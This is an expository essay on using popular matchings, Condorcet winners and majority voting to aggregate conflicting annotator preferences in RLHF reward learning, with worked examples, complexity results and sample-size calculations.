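# Popular matchings and majority rule for aggregating conflicting annotator preferences in AI training

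## Annotator disagreement and the popularity criterion

Developers train language models partly on human judgements, in a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses a model gave to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give responses of the kind they chose. Annotators often disagree about politics, tone or how long an answer should be, and RLHF has to turn their disagreement into one way of behaving.

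Popularity is a criterion for choosing an outcome when people disagree. An outcome is popular if no other possible outcome would beat it in a majority vote. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors introduced the idea in the 1970s for the problem of assigning people to partners, jobs or houses. Computer scientists have since worked out in some detail when a popular assignment exists and how long it takes to find one. The criterion does not depend on partners or houses, so one can also apply it to a language model's responses.

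### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, begins with a set of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt $x$, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far, and two responses $y$ and $y'$, and picks one. Write $P_x(y \succ y')$ for the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers $y$ to $y'$. The majority margin of $y$ over $y'$ is the share of annotators on one side minus the share on the other:

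$$M_x(y,y') = P_x(y \succ y') - P_x(y' \succ y).$$

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer $y$ and the other 40 prefer $y'$, the margin is 0.2. A positive margin means $y$ wins the vote, and zero means a tie.

The comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a model might write. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each response to a prompt one number and so extends the annotators' judgements to responses that nobody has compared. The training data contain no such numbers, only records of which response won. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, supplies the missing link. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

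$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95% of the time. Training fits the reward model by choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the winner's lead in score. This loss is about 0.05 when the winner leads by three points and about 3.05 when it trails by three, so training raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores until these adjustments balance.

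The last stage changes the language model itself. Its policy $\pi$ is its rule for answering: for each prompt, a probability for each response. Training raises the expected reward of the policy, minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ that the model started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by a constant $\beta$ that the developer sets. If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

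$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

A small example shows how much this last stage can amplify a majority. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the original policy gave each the same probability, and annotators split 60 to 40. The scores that best fit this split put the majority's response ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy gives the majority's response 60% of the time, matching the split. With $\beta = 10$, it gives that response about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that mistakes in combining judgements can look minor in the reward but become large in the policy.

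### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula can naturally be read as a model of measurement, in which each response has a true quality, every annotator perceives it imperfectly, and differing answers are errors around a common truth. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume this. The assumption is reasonable for an arithmetic question, but much less so when the prompt asks whether a joke about religion is acceptable, since some annotators will always say yes and others will always say no.

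The comparisons alone cannot show which situation holds. A 60–40 split can arise if a hundred like-minded people each pick the worse response four times in ten, or if sixty people firmly hold one view and forty firmly hold the other. The fitted lead is 0.41 either way. A policy that nearly always gives the majority's response corrects people's slips in the first case but overrules forty people in the second. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) stresses a further possibility, that some annotators click on a response without having any preference.

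Reward models seem to handle disagreement somewhat worse in practice than the formula would suggest. An ideal fit at least gives two responses similar scores when annotators are split between them. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models predicted score gaps for pairs on which annotators diverged much like those for pairs on which they largely agreed, even when training had used every annotator's label.

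If the disagreement is real, fitting the score involves more than measurement, because it combines conflicting rankings into a single ranking, as a voting rule does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes learning a reward function as a problem of preference aggregation that belongs largely to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

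This matters because sensible voting rules do not all agree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which one can think of as three responses to one prompt.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head votes, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest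 win, A's over B, and B comes first.

Anyone who fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to such data chooses one of these rules, perhaps unknowingly. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. Replacing each split with the majority's label first, as Halpern and colleagues report many developers do, amounts to yet another rule. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to preserve disagreement or average it out among the decisions that every designer of such a pipeline has to make, and finds that existing pipelines differ strikingly on this point.

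### Gärdenfors's criterion

Gärdenfors came to majority voting from a management problem, how best to assign staff to posts. Employers had treated this as optimisation, giving each person's value in each post a number and maximising the total. Gärdenfors (1973), in *Assignment Problem Based on Ordinal Preferences*, used only people's rankings and treated assignment as a problem of social choice. Reward modelling, by contrast, converts comparisons into numbers.

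Two years later, Gärdenfors (1975), in *Match making*, studied markets in which both sides have preferences, as when colleges and applicants rank each other. He focused on solutions he called majority assignments, which later authors call popular matchings.

A matching is a set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. To compare a matching $M$ with a rival $N$, let each agent vote for the one that gives that agent the better partner. An agent $u$ who does better under $M$ casts a vote of $+1$, one who does better under $N$ casts $-1$, and one with the same partner in both casts 0. Having no partner counts as worse than having any acceptable one. In the notation of Csáji (2023), in *Popular Matchings under Preference Variation*, the result of the vote is

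$$\Delta(M,N) = \sum_{u} \text{vote}_u(M,N),$$

and $M$ is popular if $\Delta(M,N) \ge 0$ for every other matching $N$. This is the majority margin again, in votes where the earlier formula had shares. Agents who are indifferent drop out of the count. If a rival makes two people better off and one worse off, and leaves 97 exactly where they were, $M$ loses by one vote and is not popular.

In the older terms of voting theory, a popular matching is a weak Condorcet winner in an election whose candidates are all the possible matchings. A Condorcet winner strictly beats every other candidate head to head, while a weak Condorcet winner only has to avoid losing to any of them. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (Brandt, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this for the assignment of houses to people, where each voter is indifferent among all the assignments that give her the same house.

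The definitions apply to language models with annotators as the voters and candidate responses to a fixed prompt as the alternatives. A response $y$ is popular if $M_x(y,y') \ge 0$ for every other candidate $y'$. In the example with 23 voters, no response is popular, since each one loses to another.

A popular matching always exists in a two-sided market without ties. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they have. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed that a stable matching always exists and gave a quick method for finding one. Gärdenfors later proved that every stable matching is popular when nobody is indifferent between two partners. Take a stable matching $M$ and any rival $N$. Two people whom $N$ newly pairs together cannot both prefer $N$, because then $M$ would not be stable. At least one of them therefore votes for $M$, so the pair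 gives $N$ no net gain. Anyone whom $N$ leaves single has no reason to vote for it either. This argument fails when preference lists can contain ties, and Gärdenfors showed that there may then be no popular matching.

### Three agents and three houses

The clearest failure comes from one-sided markets, in which only one side has preferences and votes, as when people rank houses. *Popular Matchings* (Abraham, Irving and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with three agents who all rank house $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third. The notation $(a,b,c)$ means that agent 1 gets $a$, agent 2 gets $b$ and agent 3 gets $c$.

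Changing the assignment from $(a,b,c)$ to $(c,a,b)$ moves agent 2 up from $b$ to $a$, agent 3 up from $c$ to $b$, and agent 1 down from $a$ to $c$, so the new assignment wins by two votes to one. Each of the six possible assignments loses in the same way to the one that sends whoever holds the best house to the worst and moves the other two agents up a place.

| Assignment | Loses to | Agents who gain | Agent who loses |
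|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,b,c)$ | $(c,a,b)$ | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| $(c,a,b)$ | $(b,c,a)$ | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| $(b,c,a)$ | $(a,b,c)$ | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| $(a,c,b)$ | $(c,b,a)$ | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| $(c,b,a)$ | $(b,a,c)$ | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| $(b,a,c)$ | $(a,c,b)$ | 1 and 3 | 2 |

The first three rows form a Condorcet cycle, a ring of outcomes in which each loses to the next, and the last three rows form another. No popular assignment exists.

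This example may mislead when applied to annotators. The three agents rank the houses identically and conflict only because just one of them can live in $a$. Responses to a prompt are not scarce in that sense, because all the annotators judge the same text. If they all rank three responses alike, the top one beats both others unanimously. Cycles among responses can occur only when annotators' rankings differ, as with the 23 voters above. Brandt and colleagues note that majority cycles are more frequent in assignment than in voting generally, so how often popularity fails for houses is a poor guide to how often it fails for responses.

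### What it means for such a problem to be hard

Three agents have six possible assignments to check, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Confirming that a single matching is popular directly from the definition may therefore take exponentially many votes. Abraham and colleagues found a faster method for assigning houses. Computational complexity theory studies whether such methods exist, and the literature on popular matchings uses a few of its terms.

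An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists treat this, roughly, as the line between practical and impractical. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers show that a new problem is this hard by giving a reduction, a polynomial-time method for rewriting every instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one too. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists (P≠NP), but the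 question was still open when The News International published *AI and P vs NP problem* on 28 November 2026. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture, VP≠VNP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes that conjecture as a "warmup" for P≠NP, which it does not settle.

If a matching problem is NP-complete, any problem that can express all of its instances is at least as hard. A problem that only resembles it is not necessarily hard, because it may lack the feature that the hardness reduction relied on.

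### Two literatures and two questions

Research on popular matchings and research on reward models have developed separately. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* (2025) lists matching employees to tasks, jobs to machines and medical residents to hospitals as applications. Halpern and colleagues cover majority margins, Condorcet winners and cycles at length but do not discuss popular matchings. As of December 2026, no published work appears to train a reward model by popular matching or apply a theorem about popular matchings to reward learning.

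*Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies machine learning to two-sided markets, but its standard is stability rather than popularity, and it does not concern reward models. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) is more closely related. In it, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues treat all possible responses to a prompt as candidates in an election and a language model as a probability distribution over them. They propose aiming for a maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Brandt and colleagues observe that the matching literature has its own version of this concept, called mixed popularity.

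The first question is whether popularity can govern reward learning. A reward model must assign a number to every response, including for prompts and responses that no annotator has compared, and a policy must then act on those numbers. Popularity only determines whether an outcome loses a vote. It does not rank the remaining outcomes or specify what to do when every outcome loses to some other.

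The other question is whether the hardness results for popular matchings apply to reward learning. Csáji studies markets in which preferences are uncertain or come in several versions. In two-sided markets with two complete lists of everyone's preferences, it is NP-complete to decide whether some matching is popular under both lists, and it remains NP-complete if the votes from the two lists are added together. In one-sided markets, Csáji finds polynomial-time algorithms for the same tasks. Annotators who disagree also supply several sets of preferences at once, but this alone does not make it intractable to combine their judgements by majority. Which result is relevant, if either is, depends on what the annotators are voting on and whether one choice restricts another.

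## Deciding what is compared and whose vote counts

A developer has to decide what the voters are comparing before asking whether a language model's behaviour is popular. Conitzer and colleagues list several possibilities: the few responses that annotators see for one prompt, every response the model could give to it, probability distributions over responses, and all possible settings of the network's parameters, which they consider intractable. For majority voting, the three most important options are a single response to one prompt, a whole policy that answers many prompts, and an assignment of responses to prompts under some limit, such as a cap on how often one response may appear. Whether a popular outcome exists can depend on which option the developer chooses, even if the voters' opinions stay the same.

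### How annotators differ from people seeking houses

When houses are being assigned, people vote on a proposed change only if it affects which house they get. Annotators of a prompt all vote on the same response, which someone else will usually receive, so changing it can draw a vote from every annotator. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls a preference private if it concerns only the person's own outcome and nosy if it concerns what others get. An annotator who would never build a bomb but votes against bomb-making instructions has a nosy preference.

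One could still treat annotators as the agents and responses as the houses. The matching would then assign a response to each annotator separately, as a personalised model does. If any number of people could receive the same text, every annotator would get her favourite and there would be nothing to vote on.

### Prompts in the place of agents

A better translation treats prompts as the agents and responses as the houses, so each prompt gets one response. A prompt has no preferences, so the annotators supply them. An annotator who ranks the candidate responses separately for each prompt produces a complete preference profile, and a hundred annotators produce a hundred profiles for the same market.

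| Matching | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| Agent | Prompt |
| House | Candidate response |
| Assignment | Policy that gives one response per prompt |
| One preference profile | One annotator's rankings at every prompt |
| Capacity of a house | Limit on how many prompts may get the same response |

When Csáji adds up votes across several profiles, the profiles stand for different scenarios or criteria. They can equally stand for different people, and the formula stays the same. Let $f$ and $g$ be two policies that give one response per prompt. Let $\text{vote}_{i,x}(f,g)$ be annotator $i$'s vote between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$, counted as $+1$, $-1$ or 0 as in a matching, and also 0 if she never judged prompt $x$. The total is

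$$\Delta(f,g)=\sum_i\sum_x \text{vote}_{i,x}(f,g).$$

Csáji calls an assignment sum-popular if this total is never negative, whatever the rival. One can add the votes in either order. If $n_x$ annotators have ranked the candidates for prompt $x$, and $M_x$ is the majority margin among them, then

$$\Delta(f,g)=\sum_x n_x\,M_x\big(f(x),g(x)\big).$$

The annotators at each prompt therefore act as a single agent whose votes vary in size. Its preferences may form a cycle even when each annotator's are consistent. Csáji's algorithm for one-sided markets allows for such preferences because it accepts any whole-number margins, as long as swapping the two options reverses the margin's sign.

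Halpern and colleagues describe a closely related way to compare policies. For prompts drawn from a distribution, they average the chance that one policy's response beats the other's. This is the same sum, except that each prompt is weighted by how often it comes up instead of by how many annotators judged it.

### When the vote separates into many small votes

Suppose the developer can choose the response to each prompt independently of the others, and every prompt has at least one annotator. Then a policy $f$ is popular under summed votes exactly when no candidate response beats $f(x)$ by majority at any prompt $x$.

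For one direction, suppose every response $f(x)$ is unbeaten. Then $M_x(f(x),g(x))\ge 0$ at every prompt for any rival $g$. The total is a sum of nonnegative terms, so $f$ cannot lose.

For the other direction, suppose that at some prompt $z$ a majority prefers $y$ to $f(z)$. Let $g$ be the policy that gives $y$ at $z$ and agrees with $f$ everywhere else. The margin is zero at every other prompt, so the total is $n_z M_z(f(z),y)$. This is negative, so $f$ loses to $g$ and is not popular.

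Letting the rival choose its response at random does not change the result, because the margin of $f$ against a random mixture is an average of its margins against the responses in the mixture. If $f$ loses to the mixture, it loses to at least one of those responses.

This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to test for popularity. With 100 prompts and four candidates for each, there are about $1.6\times 10^{60}$ policies, but only 600 pairs of responses to compare. Brandt and colleagues note that a weak Condorcet winner is straightforward to find in an ordinary election, whereas finding a popular assignment takes clever algorithms. Reward learning resembles the ordinary election when the response to each prompt can be chosen freely.

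The weights also do not matter, because a policy has to be unbeaten at every prompt, whether 500 annotators judged it or five. If annotators agree unanimously about 999 prompts but their preferences form a cycle at the thousandth, no policy is popular. A developer would do better to apply the criterion prompt by prompt and treat the thousandth separately, which keeps the 999 clear results.

The example of three agents who all want house $a$ has a different result when each assignment can be chosen independently. If the agents are three prompts, the houses are three responses that can each be used at any prompt, and one annotator ranks $a$ first at every prompt, then the policy that gives $a$ all three times is popular. The second half of the proof changes the response at one prompt and leaves the rest alone, which may be impossible when responses have capacity limits or when one set of reward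 parameters determines the choice at every prompt.

### One vote for each annotator

Summed voting gives an annotator a separate vote at each prompt. One could instead ask her to compare two whole policies and cast a single vote. If each annotator votes for the policy that gives her preferred response at more prompts, the winning policy can be the one that the majority opposes at every prompt.

Take three prompts, each with a short response X and a long response Y. Five annotators want the following responses.

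| Annotator | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Agreements with YYY | Agreements with XXX | Single vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | 1 | 2 | XXX |
| 2 | X | Y | X | 1 | 2 | XXX |
| 3 | Y | X | X | 1 | 2 | XXX |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 | YYY |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 | YYY |

Y wins by three votes to two at each prompt, so YYY is popular when votes are summed across prompts, with nine agreements against six for XXX. But if each annotator casts one vote on the whole policy, XXX beats YYY by three to two. Annotators 4 and 5 prefer Y at all three prompts, but each of their votes now counts the same as the vote of an annotator who prefers X at two prompts and Y at one.

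This is a form of the Ostrogorski paradox, which Rae and Daudt drew in 1976 from Ostrogorski's 1902 criticism of representation by political parties (Grandi, 2014, *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*). In their setting, voters choose the party they agree with on most issues, yet the winning party may hold the minority view on every issue.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same five voters and proves that, when all voters weigh the issues alike, only a policy that follows the majority on each issue can be unbeaten. If a policy goes against the majority on some prompt, changing it at that prompt alone produces a policy that beats it, because everyone's vote between the two depends only on that prompt. In the example, only YYY follows the majority on every prompt, and it loses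 to XXX, so no policy is popular. The majority votes form a cycle in which XXX loses to YXX, YXX loses to YYX, YYX loses to YYY, and YYY loses to XXX.

Single votes also make popularity harder to check. Baharav and colleagues show that deciding whether the majority policy is unbeaten is co-NP-hard, even when that policy is known, so a fast method would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. They start from the known hard problem of deciding whether some rival pleases every one of $n$ voters more than a particular policy does. They then add $n-1$ voters who want exactly that policy. A rival now wins a majority only if all $n$ original voters back it, so a fast method for the majority question would also settle the original one.

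Strong agreement prevents the paradox. If the majorities average at least three-quarters across prompts, the majority policy cannot lose to its exact opposite. For it to lose, more voters must disagree with it on over half the prompts than agree with it on over half, which means that more than a quarter of all individual judgements go against the majority. If the majority is at least three-quarters at every prompt, the policy cannot lose to any rival, because only the prompts where the two differ affect the vote. The majorities in the example are only 60%, so neither guarantee applies.

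Baharav and colleagues also study a pattern of opinion that prevents the paradox even without large majorities. The pattern holds if one can order the prompts, swapping the labels X and Y on some of them if necessary, so that each annotator's Ys all come at one end of the order. A computer can check for this pattern quickly, but it becomes very rare among random opinions as the numbers of prompts and voters grow. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that, unless voters or issues are few, there is always some combination of opinions that produces the paradox.

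Ordinary preference data do not show which judgements came from the same person, so they cannot be used to hold the single vote between whole policies. Suppose three annotators want YYY and two want XXX. Y again wins by three to two at each prompt, but YYY now beats every rival, because the same three people prefer it to each one. Two groups with the same margins at every prompt can therefore differ on whether a popular policy exists.

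Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two are enough, under mild structural conditions, to recover the mix of preference types. Summing votes requires only the margins at each prompt, which makes it the more practical reading for reward learning. The sum also reflects how much annotators 4 and 5 lose when XXX replaces YYY.

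Both ways of counting assume that an annotator's preference at one prompt does not depend on the responses to other prompts. Social choice theorists call such preferences separable. But if two prompts ask for jokes about the leaders of rival political parties, an annotator may accept two jokes or two refusals but object to a joke about only one leader. No ranking of responses at a single prompt can express this. The developer would have to treat the two prompts as one and let annotators compare pairs of responses, one for each prompt.

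### Unseen responses and sampled annotators

The separation result takes the candidates and the annotators as given. In practice, a developer has neither a full list of responses nor the opinions of everyone the model will affect. Dai and Fleisig (2024) explain in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* how this makes reward learning different from an election.

| | Election | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|
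| Alternatives | Fixed and finite | Samples from an unlimited space of prompts and responses |
| Voters | A fixed group, who often rank every candidate | A sample, perhaps unrepresentative, who each judge a few pairs |
| Result | A winner or a short list | A score for any response, including a new one |
| Evaluation | Formal properties of the rule, or the welfare it loses | Performance on all possible prompts and responses |

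A response that beats every current candidate may lose to one the model generates later, so any finding that a response is popular is provisional. But if a majority prefers $y'$ to $y$, then $y$ remains unpopular no matter how many candidates are added.

To extend voting to new responses, Dai and Fleisig describe each prompt-response pair by a list of numerical features. They model an annotator as a set of weights on those features, drawn at random from a population. A voting rule is then a function that scores any list of features. Their version of Condorcet's condition requires one alternative to score higher than another if the annotators' average reward for it is higher by some margin.

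That average can disagree with a majority vote. If $y$ gives three annotators one point more reward than $y'$ and gives the other two five points less, $y$ wins the vote but its average reward is 1.4 points lower. A reward model could therefore meet Dai and Fleisig's condition and still rank a popular response below one that it beats by majority vote. Their framework also compares pairs across different prompts, so it scores a poem and a proof on one scale. Popularity doesn't need such a scale, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

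*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines what counts as a separate response. A reward model scores a numerical representation of the text, so two responses with the same representation must receive the same score. In the paper's three-response example, the pooled judgements favour $y_1$ over $y_2$, $y_2$ over $y_3$, and $y_3$ over $y_1$, each two times in three. If a coarse representation does not distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, their results against $y_2$ average to an even split, so the cycle becomes a tie and every response appears unbeaten.

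A finer representation would make the cycle reappear. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss is exactly the sum of the loss from merging distinct responses and the loss from fitting one score to comparisons that no score can match. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi preferences and chatbot answers, finer representations reduced the first loss and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A test for popular responses should therefore use the annotators' comparisons of the actual texts, because a reward model may have merged responses whose comparisons conflict.

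The choice of annotators matters just as much. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample of stakeholders, the people a system will affect, much as organisers choose a citizens' assembly. Developers have more often recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms and data-labelling companies. Under summed votes with free choice, someone who labels a thousand prompts gains no extra influence over any one of them. But if annotators from one group label most of the prompts about religion, their majority decides how the model talks about religion.

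Conitzer and colleagues propose asking a jury to rank all the candidates for the same prompt, which would supply every margin needed to test popularity. They also suggest training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. A developer could then simulate a vote by a representative population, even at the moment a user sends a prompt. Because the summed vote can be split by prompt, the simulated vote could settle one prompt without considering any other. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) draws on a compact method for such predictions, which assumes that a few underlying dimensions capture most of the variation in people's preferences. Simulated votes are least reliable where the annotators are almost evenly divided, since a small prediction error can then change which response wins.

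## Testing whether any response is unbeaten

A developer who can choose the response to each prompt freely can test for popularity one prompt at a time. Once annotators have compared $m$ candidate responses to a prompt, the developer puts the majority margins in an $m \times m$ table, where row $y$ lists the margins of response $y$ against each rival. A response is popular if its row contains no negative entry. If every entry against a rival is positive, the response is also the Condorcet winner.

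Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. In terms of margins, it looks like this:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| $y_2$ | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| $y_3$ | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| $y_4$ | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

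Only the row for $y_4$ has no negative entry, so $y_4$ is the one popular response.

A margin changes sign when two responses swap places, so half of the table determines the other half. Filling it takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 4,950 for a hundred. If no two responses tie, a faster method goes down the list, keeping the winner of each comparison to face the next response, and then compares the final survivor with the rivals it has not yet met. Every other response has lost at least once, so only the survivor can be unbeaten. With a hundred responses this takes at most 197 comparisons. The method can fail when there are ties, because a response that tied with an earlier survivor may also be unbeaten.

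If every row has a negative entry, no response is popular, and the developer needs another rule for choosing. Liu and colleagues give a method that takes about $m^2$ steps to find the smallest group of responses in which each member beats every response outside the group.

### How many labels a verdict needs

The margins are usually estimates, because the annotators are a sample of a larger population. If $n$ annotators are independent random draws, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of their vote share differing from the population's by at least $t$ in a given direction is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. When the population splits 55 to 45, the sample can show a tie or the wrong winner only if its vote share is off by at least 0.05.

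To check one response against $k$ rivals with a total error of at most $\delta$, allow each comparison an error of $\delta/k$. This requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

labels per pair. The table gives the result for four responses and a total error of 5%, assuming that no vote in the population is closer than the split in the left-hand column.

| Closest split | Labels per pair to check one response against three rivals | Labels per pair to settle all six pairs |
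|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 20,472 | 23,938 |
| 55–45 | 819 | 958 |
| 60–40 | 205 | 240 |
| 70–30 | 52 | 60 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of labels needed, while adding rivals increases it only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 450 labels instead of 819, and about 110 instead of 205. The same people may judge every pair, since the calculation doesn't require the errors in different comparisons to be independent. At 55–45, 958 annotators who each rank all four responses are therefore enough to fill the whole table. The labels for any one pair must come from different annotators, because repeated labels from one person show only that person's opinion.

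Existing preference data fall well short of this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) set out to collect more overlapping judgements for the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It holds 233,319 comparisons from five countries and includes 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten annotators judged. If 60% of the population prefers one response to another, ten annotators will favour that response about 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time and favour the other 17% of the time. Only a result of nine to one or better would rule out an even split at the error level used in the table.

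A further difficulty is that the dataset records only each annotator's favourite of four responses, not how they rank the other three. A response with more first choices than another can still lose to it by majority vote. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C beats A by 15 votes to 8, although eight voters put A first and only six put C first, because the nine who put B first all prefer C to A. First choices alone show that a response beats every other only if more than half the annotators pick it, since those annotators prefer it to all the rest.

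Large panels are possible for a small number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people and showed each of them 20 of 60 prompts, so each prompt received about 5,000 choices. Full rankings from a panel that size could settle most votes that are not extremely close.

Which response wins also depends on which responses are candidates. Zhang and colleagues classified responses by the values they expressed, using two dimensions from international surveys. When 21 language models generated sets of four responses in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one response reflecting traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

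### Choosing comparisons as the results come in

A developer can save labels by deciding which pair to compare next in light of earlier results. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how far this can go. Let $\Delta_i$ be the Condorcet winner's vote share against response $i$, minus one half. A direct method, which compares the winner with each rival, needs a number of labels on the order of

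$$\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

One close rival can account for most of this sum. Saad and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by looking for another response that beats the rival by more. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by only 51 to 49, but $y_3$ beats $y_2$ by 90 to 10. By the formula behind the table above, confirming the narrow result takes 20,472 labels, while 13 are enough to show that $y_2$ loses to $y_3$. Finding a strong opponent also takes labels, and their method balances the number used in that search against the number needed to confirm the defeat.

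Their method assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, but when testing for popularity, we don't know whether one does. If every response but one has lost a comparison, the assumption makes the remaining response, $y_1$, the winner. Without it, $y_1$ might still lose to $y_2$ by 49 to 51, leaving no response unbeaten. The savings therefore help narrow the list, but the developer still has to test the last candidate against every rival.

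### Ties

A popular response may tie with another, so a sample alone cannot always confirm that a response is popular. As a vote gets closer to even, the number of labels needed to determine the winner grows without limit. No finite sample can distinguish an exact tie from a sufficiently narrow defeat.

The practical solution is to choose a tolerance. A developer might aim to reject only responses that lose to some rival by 45% to 55% or worse, and pass a response if it wins at least 47.5% of the sampled labels against every rival. With about 3,280 labels per pair, a response that ties with three rivals would pass at least 95% of the time, and one that loses to any of them by 45% to 55% or worse would pass at most 5% of the time. A response that loses more narrowly could pass or fail. Narrowing the tolerance to 49–51 would require 25 times as many labels.

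The problem disappears if the annotators are the electorate, as in the jury that Conitzer and colleagues propose. Their votes are then a complete count, so a tied count means the jury is actually tied. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari show in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that the chance of a tie between two options with an even number $n$ of voters is at most about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 8% for a panel of 100. An odd number of voters with strict preferences cannot tie.

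### Why long lists contain cycles

Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator strictly ranks all the responses and that the rankings are drawn independently from a Luce model. The model gives each response a positive weight, picks the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, and fills each later place the same way from the responses that remain. When all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture.

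If there are at least three annotators and the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, then

$$\Pr(\text{some cycle among } m \text{ responses}) \ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2m}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $m$, though they may depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, any particular three responses form a cycle with probability $1/18$, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the chance that none forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%. The chance that the 300 responses contain no cycle at all is even lower, because cycles can also involve responses from different groups.

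If there are no ties, checking groups of three responses is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, $y_3$ beats $y_4$, and $y_4$ beats $y_1$. If $y_3$ beats $y_1$, then $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ form a cycle. If $y_1$ beats $y_3$, then $y_1$, $y_3$ and $y_4$ form a cycle. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

The theorem concerns adding responses, although Dong and colleagues cite it as a result about adding annotators. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle instead levels off at about 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

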